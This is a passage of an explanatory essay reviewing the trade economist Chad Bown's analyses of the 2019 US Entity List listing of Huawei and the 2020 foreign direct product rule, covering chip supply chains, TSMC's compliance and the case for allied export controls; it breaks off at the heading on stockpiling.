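# Chad Bown on Huawei, the Entity List and the Foreign Direct Product Rule

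## Chad Bown, Huawei and the chip supply chain in 2019

In 2019 and 2020 the United States government tried to cut the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei off from the chips (semiconductors) in its products. It used export controls, which forbid selling certain goods, software or technology abroad without a licence. In May 2019 it required American companies to get a licence before supplying Huawei. From May 2020 it also restricted chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American machines. Chad Bown, a trade economist in Washington, wrote about both measures at the time and again in 2021 and 2024. Much of his argument depends on how the chip industry divides its work among companies and countries.

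### Bown and his writings on Huawei

Bown received his doctorate from the University of Wisconsin-Madison in 1999 and taught economics at Brandeis University. He worked at the World Bank from 2009 to 2016, and at the White House Council of Economic Advisers in 2010–11, then joined the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington research institute. He turned to export controls late in his career. Nearly all the pre-2020 journal articles he lists in his *Curriculum Vita* (2026) are about import tariffs, antidumping duties and World Trade Organization disputes.

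He has also hosted the podcast *Trade Talks* since August 2017, at first with the journalist Soumaya Keynes and alone since November 2021. He and Keynes published a book, *How to Win a Trade War*, in spring 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

Bown has also been a government official more recently. He became chief economist of the US State Department on 29 January 2024, the date in Bown's *Curriculum Vita* of that month (2024), and returned to the Peterson Institute in January 2025. His main writings on Huawei are these:

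- **May 2020:** Bown (2020), in *Export Controls*, traced the change in US export policy since 2017. He submitted the paper in late April, when the second Huawei measure was still a plan that newspapers were reporting.
- **September 2020:** "How Trump's export curbs on semiconductors and equipment hurt the US technology sector", an article for the Peterson Institute, supplied much of the Huawei material in his next paper.
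- **December 2020:** Bown (2020), in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*, set both measures against the industry's history since its trade conflict with Japan in the 1980s.
- **July 2021:** Bown (2021), in *The Missing Chips*, retold the episode for readers of *Foreign Affairs* and called for controls that allied countries would share.
- **Autumn 2024:** Bown and Wang (2024), in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, looked back on the Huawei controls briefly, within a survey of how governments support their chip industries. Dan Wang was then a fellow at Yale Law School's China centre.

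The 2024 article came out while Bown was at the State Department, though it lists only his Peterson post. He and Wang had probably written most of it earlier, since they last checked one of its web sources on 31 December 2023.

### From design software to finished chip

In the 1980s IBM and AT&T designed and manufactured chips for their own products, while Intel designed and manufactured chips to sell. Intel still does both, as do Micron and Samsung. But Bown estimates that a new chip factory cost more than $10 billion by 2020, and few companies with a good design could afford one. Many now only design chips and pay others to manufacture them. These companies, which include Qualcomm and Nvidia in the United States, are called "fabless" because they have no fabrication plant. Companies that manufacture chips to order are called foundries. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) pioneered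 the foundry business in 1987 with $100 million from the Taiwanese government. Its founder, Morris Chang, had spent a long career at Texas Instruments.

Huawei had its own chip designer, a subsidiary called HiSilicon. A chip that HiSilicon designed and TSMC manufactured relied heavily on American technology, even though no American company designed, made or bought it.

HiSilicon's engineers begin with chip design software, also called electronic design automation or EDA. An advanced chip has billions of switches, too many to place by hand, so the engineers describe what the circuit should do and use the software to lay it out and check it. Three companies headquartered in the United States, Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics, dominated the supply of this software. Many designers also license ready-made blueprints from Arm, a Japanese-owned British company.

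The finished design then goes to TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan that builds the circuit in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. One machine deposits a film on the wafer. A lithography machine then uses light to project the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating called photoresist. An etching machine removes the material that the pattern leaves exposed, and inspection equipment looks for faults. TSMC repeats these steps many times on each wafer. According to the industry analysts whom Bown cited, one supplier held more than half of the world market for each of the four kinds of machine: Applied Materials for deposition, ASML for lithography, Lam Research for etching and KLA for inspection. ASML is Dutch, and the other three are Californian.

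In the last stage, packaging, a specialist company cuts the wafer into separate chips, tests them and encloses them so that they can go into a device. This is the most labour-intensive stage and brings in only about 6% of the industry's revenue. Most packaging firms are in Asia, including ASE in Taiwan and JCET in China. The chip then goes to a Huawei assembly line, and it may never have entered the United States.

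These are the market shares that Bown relied on in December 2020. They describe the industry of that time.

| Part of the chain | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Mentor Graphics (US) | about 85% of the world market |
| Chipmaking equipment, all types | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US) | more than 40% |
| Chipmaking equipment, all types | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | about another third |
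| Lithography machines alone | ASML | 75% |
| Sales by fabless companies | US firms such as Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia | 65% in 2019 |
| Manufacturing capacity | plants located in the US, whoever owns them | less than 15% |

American companies were strongest in chip design and in the tools for designing and making chips, but manufacturing had mostly moved to Asia. If the US government wanted to use the industry against a foreign customer, it therefore had a great deal of leverage over inputs but rather little over finished chips.

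The equipment shares come from market data for 2017 and 2018, so they were already two years old when Bown used them. The 85% figure for design software comes from a report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's trade body, which opposed the controls. That figure also depends on which firms count as American. Mentor Graphics had belonged to the German company Siemens since 2017, but Bown counted it as a US firm because it still listed its headquarters as Oregon. Four years later, Bown and Wang listed it as German under its new name, Siemens EDA.

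A foundry needs every kind of equipment and cannot make up for a missing etching machine by buying a second lithography machine. A supplier that dominates one step can therefore hold up the whole factory, even if its share of total equipment sales is modest. Bown and Wang gave ASML as the extreme case, since it was the only company in the world that made the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips.

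Huawei could not simply turn to a Chinese foundry either. China's main foundry, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), had existed since 2000, but in 2020 Bown placed Chinese production at least a generation or two behind the leading factories. Citing a 2021 industry report, Bown and Wang put TSMC's share of the smallest and fastest chips at 92% and Samsung's at the remaining 8%.

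### Huawei's two businesses and the two security worries

Huawei's revenue in 2019 was about as large as Microsoft's, and most of it came from two businesses that used many chips. The larger one, consumer products, brought in 54% of revenue. Huawei shipped 240 million smartphones that year and had about 20% of the world market.

Huawei's other main business was equipment for telephone companies, which brought in 35% of its revenue. The important product in this business was the base station, which connects phones and other devices to a mobile network by radio. Operators were beginning to build fifth-generation (5G) networks, which their planners expected to carry traffic for driverless cars and remote surgery as well as phone calls. In 2019 Huawei had 27.5% of the world market for 5G base stations, just behind Sweden's Ericsson with 30% and ahead of Finland's Nokia with 24.5% and Samsung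 with 6.5%. No American company was a serious contender, and Bown thought this limited Washington's options because it had no national producer to subsidise or favour in public purchasing.

Bown reported that Western governments had two main worries about this equipment. One was that China's national security law could compel Huawei to collect personal, corporate or military data that crossed its foreign networks and hand them over to the government. He cited an allegation that Huawei equipment had helped the Chinese government spy on the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia.

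The second worry was poor workmanship. Any competent hacker can break into badly secured equipment, whether or not the manufacturer means harm. The evidence here was more direct, because Britain had a board that oversaw the inspection of Huawei's products. In 2019 the board reported that it had seen "nothing to give confidence in Huawei's capacity to fix" the weaknesses in its development process. The governments of the United States, Britain, Australia, France and Sweden later decided against Huawei equipment for their 5G networks.

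Huawei could in principle have repaired its software, and outside inspectors could have checked the repairs, but better engineering would not have released the company from a legal duty to the Chinese state. In his 2021 article, Bown called Huawei's ties to the Communist Party the more worrisome of the two problems.

Both worries were about Huawei's network equipment, the smaller of its two businesses, not its phones. Bown, an economist, did not try to settle how serious the worries were, and in the May 2020 paper he expressly declined to define US national security interests. He took the threat as a premise and asked whether export controls were a sensible way to meet it.

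### Export licences and the Entity List

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale abroad. The seller applies, and officials may grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles licences for most commercial goods. Bown opened his May 2020 paper with a simple example. That January, the US government had announced a licence requirement for certain artificial intelligence software that analyses satellite images. American companies could still sell the software in the United States and Canada without a licence, but they needed one to sell it anywhere else.

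Unlike that rule, which applies to particular products, the Entity List restricts sales to particular customers. It is BIS's list of foreign organisations to which no one may supply items covered by US export rules without a licence. A chip that an American company could freely sell to one Chinese phone maker needs a licence if the buyer is on the list, even when the chip is not sensitive. BIS can still approve individual sales, but the supplier has to wait for a decision and cannot count on approval.

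The effect of any such control also depends on who else sells the same item. A control is unilateral if one country imposes it alone and multilateral if the other main supplier countries impose it too. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions through an informal committee, COCOM, in which every member had a veto. Its successor since 1995, the Wassenaar Arrangement, also works by voluntary agreement and had 42 member countries by 2020, including Russia but not China. Its members accept that there is little point in controlling an item that non-members already sell.

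The US Congress took a similar view in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which passed with large majorities from both parties. The act describes unilateral controls on widely available goods as generally less effective, and it requires the government to seek foreign agreement when it restricts a new technology. Bown summarised one clause as meaning that the government should drop such a control if other countries had not adopted it within three years. The wording he quoted in a footnote is weaker, since it says that after three years officials "may determine" whether security concerns justify keeping the control without other countries. The clause also covers only technologies that BIS has newly identified as "emerging" or "foundational", so it put no time limit on an Entity List entry.

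The United States imposed its controls on Huawei unilaterally. Once Huawei was on the Entity List, Synopsys needed a licence to supply HiSilicon with design software, and an American chipmaker needed one to ship to Huawei from a plant in Texas. TSMC, which manufactured in Taiwan, could keep filling Huawei's orders for the time being.

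## The 2019 Entity List listing and why Bown judged it ineffective

The listing grew out of a criminal case. In January 2019 the US Department of Justice indicted Huawei, alleging among other things that it had laundered money, stolen American technology and helped Iran avoid sanctions. Huawei denied the charges. Bown called the indictment the "legal hook" for the export controls that followed. He wrote in 2021 that the case had little to do with 5G networks on paper. He had no doubt that worries about those networks motivated the prosecutors, though he gave no evidence for this.

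### What the listing covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites a 13-count indictment in New York, concentrates on the Iran charges and does not mention 5G. The law requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. A committee drawn from several government departments makes that judgement. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

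The listing covered Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States, including HiSilicon, because officials expected Huawei to use its affiliates to get around the controls. In August the Bureau of Industry and Security added 46 more affiliates. Officials would apply a "presumption of denial" to applications to supply any of these companies, meaning they would normally refuse them.

The listing stopped sales of American-made chips to Huawei and also cut HiSilicon off from American design software. Bown described the software cutoff as an indirect way of cutting off Huawei's chips. It would take time to hurt Huawei, because TSMC could keep making HiSilicon's existing chips while HiSilicon struggled to design new ones.

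Four days after the listing, BIS softened it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) permitted four kinds of dealing with Huawei for 90 days:

- maintaining networks that were already running, under contracts signed by 16 May;
- servicing and updating handsets that were already on sale;
- telling Huawei about security flaws in its products;
- working with Huawei on 5G standards in recognised international bodies.

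These exemptions mainly protected people who already used Huawei equipment. They did not let an American company sell chips to Huawei for a new phone. BIS extended the licence several times, finally to 13 August 2020, according to the notice quoted in Visual Compliance's *Temporary General License* (2020).

### Too broad and too narrow

In December 2020 Bown argued that the listing was potentially both too broad and too narrow. It was too broad if only Huawei's base stations posed a danger, because stopping American companies from selling it smartphone chips then brought no security benefit. Phones were the larger of Huawei's two businesses.

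Bown made this objection conditional. At the end of the same paper, he asked whether Huawei could use profits from phones to cover losses on network equipment. If it could, damaging the phone business might help protect the networks. He did not answer the question, though the "too broad" charge partly depends on the answer.

The listing was too narrow because Huawei could still buy the chips it needed for base stations. Samsung could sell it chips from South Korea, and TSMC could supply chips from Taiwan, including ones designed by American fabless companies. Bown thought this gap mattered more to US policymakers than the cost to American industry did. By 2021 he had dropped most of his qualifications and was writing that export controls imposed by the United States alone were "bound to flop".

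### Which foreign-made chips needed a licence

In *Foreign Affairs*, Bown wrote that the 2019 controls could do nothing about chips made abroad, because US law was designed to stop exports from the United States. That is too strong, because the listing also covered "reexports", so a distributor in Singapore needed a licence to send Huawei a chip made in Texas.

Some foreign-made products also needed a licence under the de minimis rule, which Bown's article does not mention. The US Export Administration Regulations covered a foreign-made product bound for China if controlled American content made up more than 25% of its value. A circuit board assembled in Taiwan with expensive American chips could cross that threshold. But American parts counted as controlled only if they would themselves need a licence for China, and many ordinary chips did not.

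American content would normally make up far less than 25% of the value of a chip that HiSilicon designed and TSMC made. HiSilicon's engineers used American software and TSMC used American machines, but neither became part of the chip, so their value did not count. The same was true of a chip that Qualcomm designed and TSMC made. An older, narrower version of the foreign direct product rule covered a few goods made with especially sensitive American technology, but not most commercial chips.

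Bown's sentence therefore needs correcting, but his conclusion still holds. The de minimis rule covered foreign products that contained a lot of controlled American hardware, but not the Taiwanese and South Korean chips that worried him.

Bown argued that the rule also discouraged chipmakers from investing in the United States, because they faced limits there that no other country applied. An American company needed a licence to supply Huawei from a plant in Texas but often not from a contractor's plant in Taiwan.

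### Could Huawei replace American chips?

Bown's broadest evidence was that exports from the United States made up just 5% of China's chip imports. China bought much more from Taiwan and South Korea. He concluded that American exporters had no market power.

The 5% figure shows that most of China's imported chips came from places where the listing had little reach, but it does not measure how much China depended on American companies. Trade statistics of this kind record where a chip comes from, not who designed it, so a Qualcomm chip made by TSMC counts as Taiwanese. The figure is also an average across all kinds of chip, and the lack of one cheap component can halt a manufacturer's production.

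The Semiconductor Industry Association addressed that last problem in a July 2020 study of 5G networks, which Bown quoted. The association counted more than 50 critical chip types in the radio equipment of a competitive 5G network and found only three that might be hard to obtain outside the United States. It reported that suppliers were already using or developing an alternative for each of the three.

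This is Bown's most relevant evidence, because it concerns the equipment Washington was worried about. But the association said much of the work on alternatives was happening at HiSilicon, which had lost access to new American design software. Chips HiSilicon had not yet finished designing were a less secure substitute than chips Samsung already sold. The association also opposed the controls, so it had an interest in the result.

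Independent research supports the general point that listed Chinese companies found other suppliers. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and revised in 2025, matched US export control lists with records of which companies supply which. Listed Chinese companies lost American suppliers but gained Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Revenue rose at non-US suppliers that already sold to these companies, especially those in US-allied countries.

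Counting suppliers says nothing about quality, however. A company can replace every American supplier and still end up with worse chips.

### What American suppliers lost

Bown's main figure for the cost was that more than 20% of the American chip industry's revenue came from Huawei and other Chinese companies. He took it from a March 2020 Boston Consulting Group report that the Semiconductor Industry Association had commissioned. The figure includes American companies' chips that were made abroad, so it is not comparable with the 5% share of Chinese imports. It also covers all Chinese customers, so it measures how much the industry stood to lose in a general break with China, which is much more than it could lose from the Huawei listing alone.

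The same report described a spiral in which lost sales leave less money for research, chips become less competitive, and sales fall further. Bown repeated the argument in May 2020. But the consultants were modelling a future in which many foreign companies stopped buying American inputs, and the 2019 listing had not caused that.

Crosignani and colleagues measured the losses of 156 American suppliers whose Chinese customers the US government had placed on an export control list between 2010 and 2022. Over the weeks around the announcement, the suppliers' shares fell an average of 2.5% relative to what wider market movements would predict. That was about $857 million per company, or $130 billion in all.

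They also compared affected suppliers with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. Over the next three years:

- revenue fell by 8.6% relative to the comparison group;
- employment fell by 6.6%;
- the suppliers did not make up for lost Chinese customers with new ones at home or in allied countries;
- they also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps for fear that these would pass goods on to listed companies.

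These results support Bown's claim that controls hurt American companies, and they do not depend on the industry's own forecasts. They are less informative about his more alarming prediction of a rapid downward spiral. The suppliers' capital spending did not fall significantly, which counts against that prediction, but Bown was mostly concerned about research spending, which is a separate item.

The estimates also pool many Chinese companies, so they do not show Huawei's share of the damage. The $130 billion is a fall in share values, which partly reflects investors' fears about later controls, not a total of lost sales.

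*CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 US Census Bureau study, found a similar spillover after the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014. Affected American companies also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

### The government's case

Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, wrote the fullest official defence of the listing, *U.S. National Security Export Controls and Huawei* (Ford, 2020). He too had a stake in the argument, because his bureau had nominated Huawei for the list. He gave three reasons for controlling sales to the company.

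One of Ford's reasons was the theft of American technology by Chinese companies, which he held was part of a pattern organised by the state. He thought American exporters should think carefully before dealing with them. Another was Huawei's work for the Chinese military. He reported that Huawei had sold communications technology to the body then in charge of China's missile forces, and that it cooperated with an institute that had helped design nuclear submarines. His last reason was human rights, since Chinese police used Huawei technology for surveillance and Huawei offered similar systems to foreign governments.

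Protecting 5G networks was not among the three. Ford agreed that a country that relied on Huawei's 5G equipment gave Beijing power over its network, but he put this in a footnote and called it "not directly relevant" to export controls. Bown had judged the listing almost entirely by whether it kept chips out of Huawei's base stations, which by Ford's account was not what export controls were for.

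The nature of the problem matters most for the charge that the listing was too broad. A phone chip is harmless if the problem is a particular piece of equipment, but if the problem is a company that steals technology and works with the army, any sale helps it, so restricting all sales makes sense.

Ford also argued that the listing had a benefit Bown did not consider, because it let officials learn from licence applications what Huawei was buying. They had not known this before May 2019, when most American exports to the company did not need a licence. Ford added that listing a company did not mean refusing every sale to it. Even if Huawei could buy substitutes abroad, officials still learned about the sales that American companies applied to make. But the government could have had the same information by requiring licences and routinely approving harmless sales, so this benefit does not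 explain the presumption of denial.

In 2021, Bown called the policy "lose-lose" because it hurt American companies and failed to reduce the security threat. The evidence that it hurt American companies is good. Ford did not dispute that claim with figures or estimate what the listing had cost American suppliers.

Whether the listing was ineffective depends on its aim. If the aim was to deny Huawei the chips for 5G equipment, Bown was probably right, because most of them were available elsewhere. If it was to see what Huawei bought, or to keep American companies from profiting from surveillance, the listing achieved something even when Huawei found another supplier. Weakening a company that served the Chinese military is a harder case, because foreign chips would work about as well for the military as American ones.

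There is some evidence that listings do weaken companies. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, compared listed and unlisted Chinese companies from 2012 to 2024. They estimated that listing reduced a company's revenue by 58% and its workforce by 33%, but found no significant effect on measures of whether it would survive.

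That effect is much larger than Bown's "bound to flop" would suggest. But it is an average over many companies, most far smaller than Huawei, and it covers years in which the United States added much tougher controls, so it cannot show what the 2019 listing alone did to Huawei.

Ford came close to agreeing with Bown about the gap that Bown thought most important. He acknowledged that many kinds of chip technology were widely available around the world. He explained that the government changed its rules in May 2020 to stop Huawei from avoiding the controls by designing chips and having them made abroad with American tools.

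## The 2020 foreign direct product rule and the choice it gave TSMC

On 15 May 2020, a year after the listing, the US government moved against Huawei's foreign-made chips by widening the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies US export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, the purpose was to close the gap that Ford had described.

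### Whose design and whose machines

The text of the May rule, in the Federal Register (2020), added a footnote to the Entity List and attached it to Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates. A foreign-made chip now needed a licence if it met all of these conditions:

- Huawei or a listed affiliate, such as HiSilicon, had designed it;
- the factory made it with essential equipment that was itself a product of certain American technology or software;
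- the seller knew that it was going to Huawei or a listed affiliate.

"Essential" equipment included testing machines, and BIS later explained that it meant any covered machine involved at any stage of production, so a single machine was enough to meet this requirement. A foreign machine, such as one from the Netherlands or Japan, also counted if its manufacturer had used the specified American technology to make it.

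Foundries could deliver chips without a licence until 14 September if they had started making them before 15 May.

The May rule had an obvious loophole, since Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received eleven comments on the rule. A few commenters pointed out ways Huawei could keep buying chips, and others complained that a foundry could not always tell whether a design was Huawei's, because many companies contribute to a chip's design. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), in force from 17 August, solved both problems by dropping the condition that the design be Huawei's. The rule now covered chips "no matter from whose design" if they were going into anything that Huawei made or ordered, or if Huawei took any part in the sale.

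The table shows the difference, assuming that TSMC and Samsung had at least one covered machine on each production line.

| Chip sold to Huawei | May rule | August rule |
|---|---|---|
| HiSilicon's design, TSMC's factory | licence needed | licence needed |
| Qualcomm's design, TSMC's factory | not covered | licence needed |
| Samsung's design, Samsung's factory | not covered | licence needed |
| Any design, with no American software or technology behind the chip or the machines | not covered | not covered |

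Bown wrote in December 2020 that the controls introduced from May gave foreign chipmakers such as TSMC and Samsung a choice between ending sales to Huawei and finding other manufacturing equipment. Foreign chipmakers in general faced that choice only under the August version. Under the May rule, Samsung could have gone on selling Huawei its own chips, but TSMC could not continue as before because the rule covered chips made to Huawei's designs. Bown first wrote about the episode in his Peterson Institute article of 28 September, six weeks after the August rule, which may be why he treated the two versions as one policy.

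His summary also simplifies the law. The rule required a licence for the chips and did not itself take away anyone's machines. But a foundry that shipped without a licence would break US law, and the government could then cut it off from American exports. The government had ordered this punishment for ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, in April 2018, before President Trump intervened.

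A foundry could also apply for a licence, although BIS would normally refuse. Under the August rule, officials would consider applications case by case if the chips could support only 4G or older equipment. Ford had argued three months earlier that 5G was not directly relevant to export controls, yet BIS now used 5G capability to decide which applications got this review. This makes it fairer to judge the 2020 controls by their effect on 5G networks, as Bown did.

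### The bet on TSMC

Bown had described TSMC's choice before the rule existed. In February 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials were considering using American chipmaking equipment as leverage. Trump objected to such restrictions on Twitter the next day, but by late March officials were reportedly going ahead. In the paper he submitted on 29 April, Bown called the plan a bet that companies like TSMC would value American equipment more than future sales to Huawei. He wrote that if Japanese and South Korean companies could supply similar machines and their governments did not join the controls, TSMC might keep Huawei as a customer and drop its American suppliers.

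TSMC stood to lose one of its largest customers by giving up Huawei. In 2019 it earned NT$152.9 billion, about $5 billion, from a client listed in its accounts as "Customer B". That was 14% of its revenue, up from 8% the year before. TSMC did not name the client, but Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020) identified Huawei as TSMC's second-largest customer.

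Losing American tools would have threatened the 86% of TSMC's revenue that came from customers other than Huawei, because each of the three big American toolmakers dominated a step that a chip factory cannot skip. Losing 16% of that revenue would have cost TSMC about as much as losing Huawei, which provided the other 14% of the total. If other customers had taken up half of Huawei's orders, a loss of 8% would have been enough to match the cost of losing Huawei. Counterpoint Research predicted that TSMC would feel compelled to comply with the rule.

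TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told shareholders in June that orders from other customers could fill the gap, according to Caixin's *Other Customers Could Fill Gap Left By Huawei, TSMC Chief Says* (2020). The damage from losing American tools, by contrast, would have grown with time. TSMC's existing machines might have kept running for a while, but the company was expanding production of its newest chips and planned to start volume production of the next generation in 2022. In July it raised its 2020 capital budget to between $16 billion and $17 billion, more than three times what it had earned from Huawei in 2019.

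TSMC gave up Huawei as a customer, taking no new orders after 15 May and planning to stop shipping when the grace period ended. On TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said it would follow the rules "fully, no doubt about it". He expected revenue to grow by more than 20% that year in dollar terms, after allowing for the new rule, but the chief financial officer called some short-term impact inevitable.

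The 2020 rule worked, at least in the short run, and the US government did not need the Taiwanese, Japanese or South Korean governments to impose controls of their own. A unilateral control could work this time because TSMC could not quickly replace the machines it needed, whereas Huawei had mostly been able to buy the chips withheld under the 2019 listing from other suppliers.

TSMC also announced on 15 May that it intended to build an advanced factory in Arizona. This complicates Bown's argument that the controls discouraged chipmakers from investing in the United States, although federal and state governments had promised to support the project, which may have offset any such effect.

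### When an export ban shifts costs onto allies

In the same April paper, Bown used a simple hypothetical model to ask when a country should restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. In this model, the United States is a "large" supplier, meaning the world price rises when American companies sell less abroad.

Suppose selling a machine abroad creates a security danger, but using it at home does not. The danger falls on people other than the buyer and seller, so they trade too much. Economists treat this problem like pollution and recommend acting on its source, the export sale, which means restricting exports is the best policy. If the danger outweighs the benefit of even the most valuable sale, the best policy is a complete ban.

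Even if there were no danger, a restriction would keep more machines in the United States, making them cheaper there and more expensive abroad. American chipmakers would gain, but American toolmakers would lose more than the chipmakers gained. Abroad, chipmakers such as TSMC would lose more than rival toolmakers in Japan or South Korea gained. A small export tax could leave the United States better off because the government would collect the revenue, but the US Constitution forbids export taxes, and a ban raises no revenue.

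A government might impose the restriction anyway if it cared more about its chipmakers than its toolmakers. It would have another reason if chipmakers' costs fall as they produce more. American chipmakers would then expand and their costs would fall, while TSMC would produce less and its costs would rise.

Allies may be unable to tell whether an export restriction responds to a real security danger or serves a commercial motive. The US government might have to expose an intelligence source to prove the danger is real. Bown thought it had also damaged its credibility in 2018, when it called steel imports a threat to national security even though most came from friendly countries. If other governments suspect a commercial motive and restrict their own exports in return, everyone ends up worse off.

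Bown's model explains allied suspicion well but does not closely fit the Huawei rule. US officials were worried about what Huawei would do with the chips, not about American machines in TSMC's factories, and they wanted American toolmakers to keep selling to TSMC as long as it complied. TSMC did comply, so it lost Huawei as a customer, but the rule did not create the shortage of machines abroad that raises costs in the model.

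BIS did give allies some reason to suspect a commercial motive. It widened the rule in August partly because foreign companies had been able to sell Huawei goods that American companies could not, which it said created "an uneven playing field". But BIS refused one commenter's request to let American companies sell Huawei ordinary chips in place of HiSilicon's designs, and said it would treat American and foreign chips alike. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents the American chipmakers that would gain in Bown's model, opposed the August rule.

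### Designing out American tools

Bown worried that, over the longer term, foreign chipmakers would "design out" American technology, replacing it with foreign equipment and software so that US controls no longer applied to them. The US government would then lose its leverage, and American toolmakers would lose their customers.

His direct evidence came from SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association. In an August 2020 statement carried by Semiconductor Digest, SEMI claimed that the May rule had already reduced sales of American goods to companies unrelated to Huawei by $17 million. It predicted that the August rule would make American suppliers look unreliable and lead more foreign customers to design them out.

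The $17 million covers only the first two months, so it could have been an early sign of something larger. But it was about a thousandth of TSMC's capital budget for that year, and the figure came from an association that was lobbying against the rule.

According to Bown, the March 2020 Boston Consulting Group study estimated the possible loss at tens of billions of dollars a year, but only if foreign chipmakers did not stay with their American suppliers. TSMC chose its American suppliers over Huawei, so the 2020 rule did not set off the spiral the study described. The study could still prove right if foreign chipmakers complied at first but later replace their American machines.

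One covered machine was enough to trigger the rule, so a foundry that replaced nine-tenths of its American equipment would still need a licence to supply Huawei. Buying from Tokyo Electron or ASML would not help if their machines depended on the specified American technology. Bown wrote in 2021 that these two companies had suddenly become "much more attractive suppliers", but he did not mention this limit. Over time, this limit might encourage Japanese and Dutch toolmakers to remove American technology from their products.

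Later evidence of designing out mostly concerns China. In Export Compliance Daily's *American Toolmakers Viewed as 'Biggest Losers' in US-China Chip War* (2024), the consultant Paul Triolo said that foreign toolmakers were gaining market share in China because they did not face the same restrictions as their American competitors. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that broad unilateral controls have sped up Chinese efforts to do without American tools.

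Both support Bown's view that unilateral controls help foreign competitors, but they are about restrictions on selling machines to China, which the United States tightened sharply in October 2022. Bown's 2020 warning was about chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, which could still buy American machines and had to replace them only if they wanted to supply Huawei. Losses in China do not show that TSMC or Samsung replaced their American machines.

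Even in China, the controls are not the only cause. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that a Chinese government plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology as early as 2006. It adds that Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the Biden administration's controls. The 2006 plan is better evidence, because by 2021 China had already seen what the United States did to Huawei.

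### The case for controls shared with allies

At the end of his December 2020 paper, Bown asked whether a narrower policy would have made more sense. American companies could have sold China all but their most sophisticated chips, while the government blocked exports of chipmaking equipment and design software. Chip sales would have continued to pay for American research, and Chinese factories would have struggled to catch up. He left open whether such a policy could last.

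By July 2021 Bown was arguing for controls on fewer technologies, enforced by allied governments on their own companies. He reasoned that the threat to withhold American tools would work only until foreign chipmakers found other suppliers. If other toolmaking countries applied the same limits, switching suppliers would no longer help. He wanted a short list of technologies because many governments would have to enforce it, and he thought trying to control everything would probably end in "controlling nothing".

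He also doubted that allies would tolerate American rules for long, since their leaders would have to justify the lost sales and sovereignty at home. European companies had already accused the Trump administration of designing the controls to help their American competitors.

Bown expected shared controls to make China more confrontational and lead it to buy less from every country that took part. He therefore proposed that the allies jointly fund chip research to replace some of the lost revenue. He also supported Open RAN, a set of common standards that would let telephone companies combine 5G equipment from different manufacturers. These standards would make it harder for any one company to dominate the market, as another supplier might if Huawei were destroyed.

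In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment, which supports Bown's view that the home countries of ASML and Tokyo Electron had to take part. The two governments acted after the United States had imposed its October 2022 controls alone. Bown had expected unilateral controls to wear out allies' patience, but in this case closer cooperation followed, and American pressure may even have helped to bring it about.

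When Bown discussed sharing the Huawei controls in April 2020, he meant that Japan and South Korea would also restrict equipment sales to companies like TSMC. The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 were mainly a way to keep advanced machines out of Chinese factories, and they did not repeat the choice that the United States had given TSMC.

The controls also left gaps. In August 2024, Triolo complained about unequal restrictions. In November 2025, a US House subcommittee held a hearing on loopholes in the controls on chipmaking tools and their parts. One witness was Chris McGuire, a former White House official, whose *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025) called for stronger controls.

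### Huawei's phones and networks

Huawei stockpiled components in the months before the September 2020 deadline, which lifted exports from Taiwan and South Korea that summer. The Atlantic Council's *The illusion of decoupling the semiconductor industry* reported that Huawei still ran short of chips for its best phones after the deadline, and that its phones were becoming more expensive in China.

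In November Huawei announced that it was selling Honor, part of its phone business. Bown took this as an implicit admission that the controls had some effect. The sale is good evidence of damage to the phone business, but that damage matters for 5G security only if phone profits had been supporting Huawei's network equipment, a question Bown had left open.

The effect on network equipment is harder to isolate. A stockpile of chips lasts longer in that business, because Huawei sold far fewer base stations than phones. Britain also decided in July 2020 to bar Huawei from its 5G network, and the United States was pressing other countries to do the same. A fall in Huawei's base station sales after 2020 could therefore reflect such bans as well as a lack of chips.

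In July 2021 Bown thought that the 2019 and 2020 controls together might eventually hurt Huawei's 5G sales enough to protect American security, though it was too early to be sure. This was a concession, because he called unilateral controls "bound to flop" in the same article. He still thought the "extreme collateral damage" made a different approach necessary. The losses to American suppliers are well documented, but in 2021 the claim that foreign chipmakers would abandon American tools was still mostly a forecast.

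## China's response and Bown's later assessments

Bown expected the Chinese government to answer the controls with a more aggressive industrial policy. The first response, however, came from Chinese companies, which bought American chips and chipmaking machines while they still could.

### Stockpiling and the Phase One deal

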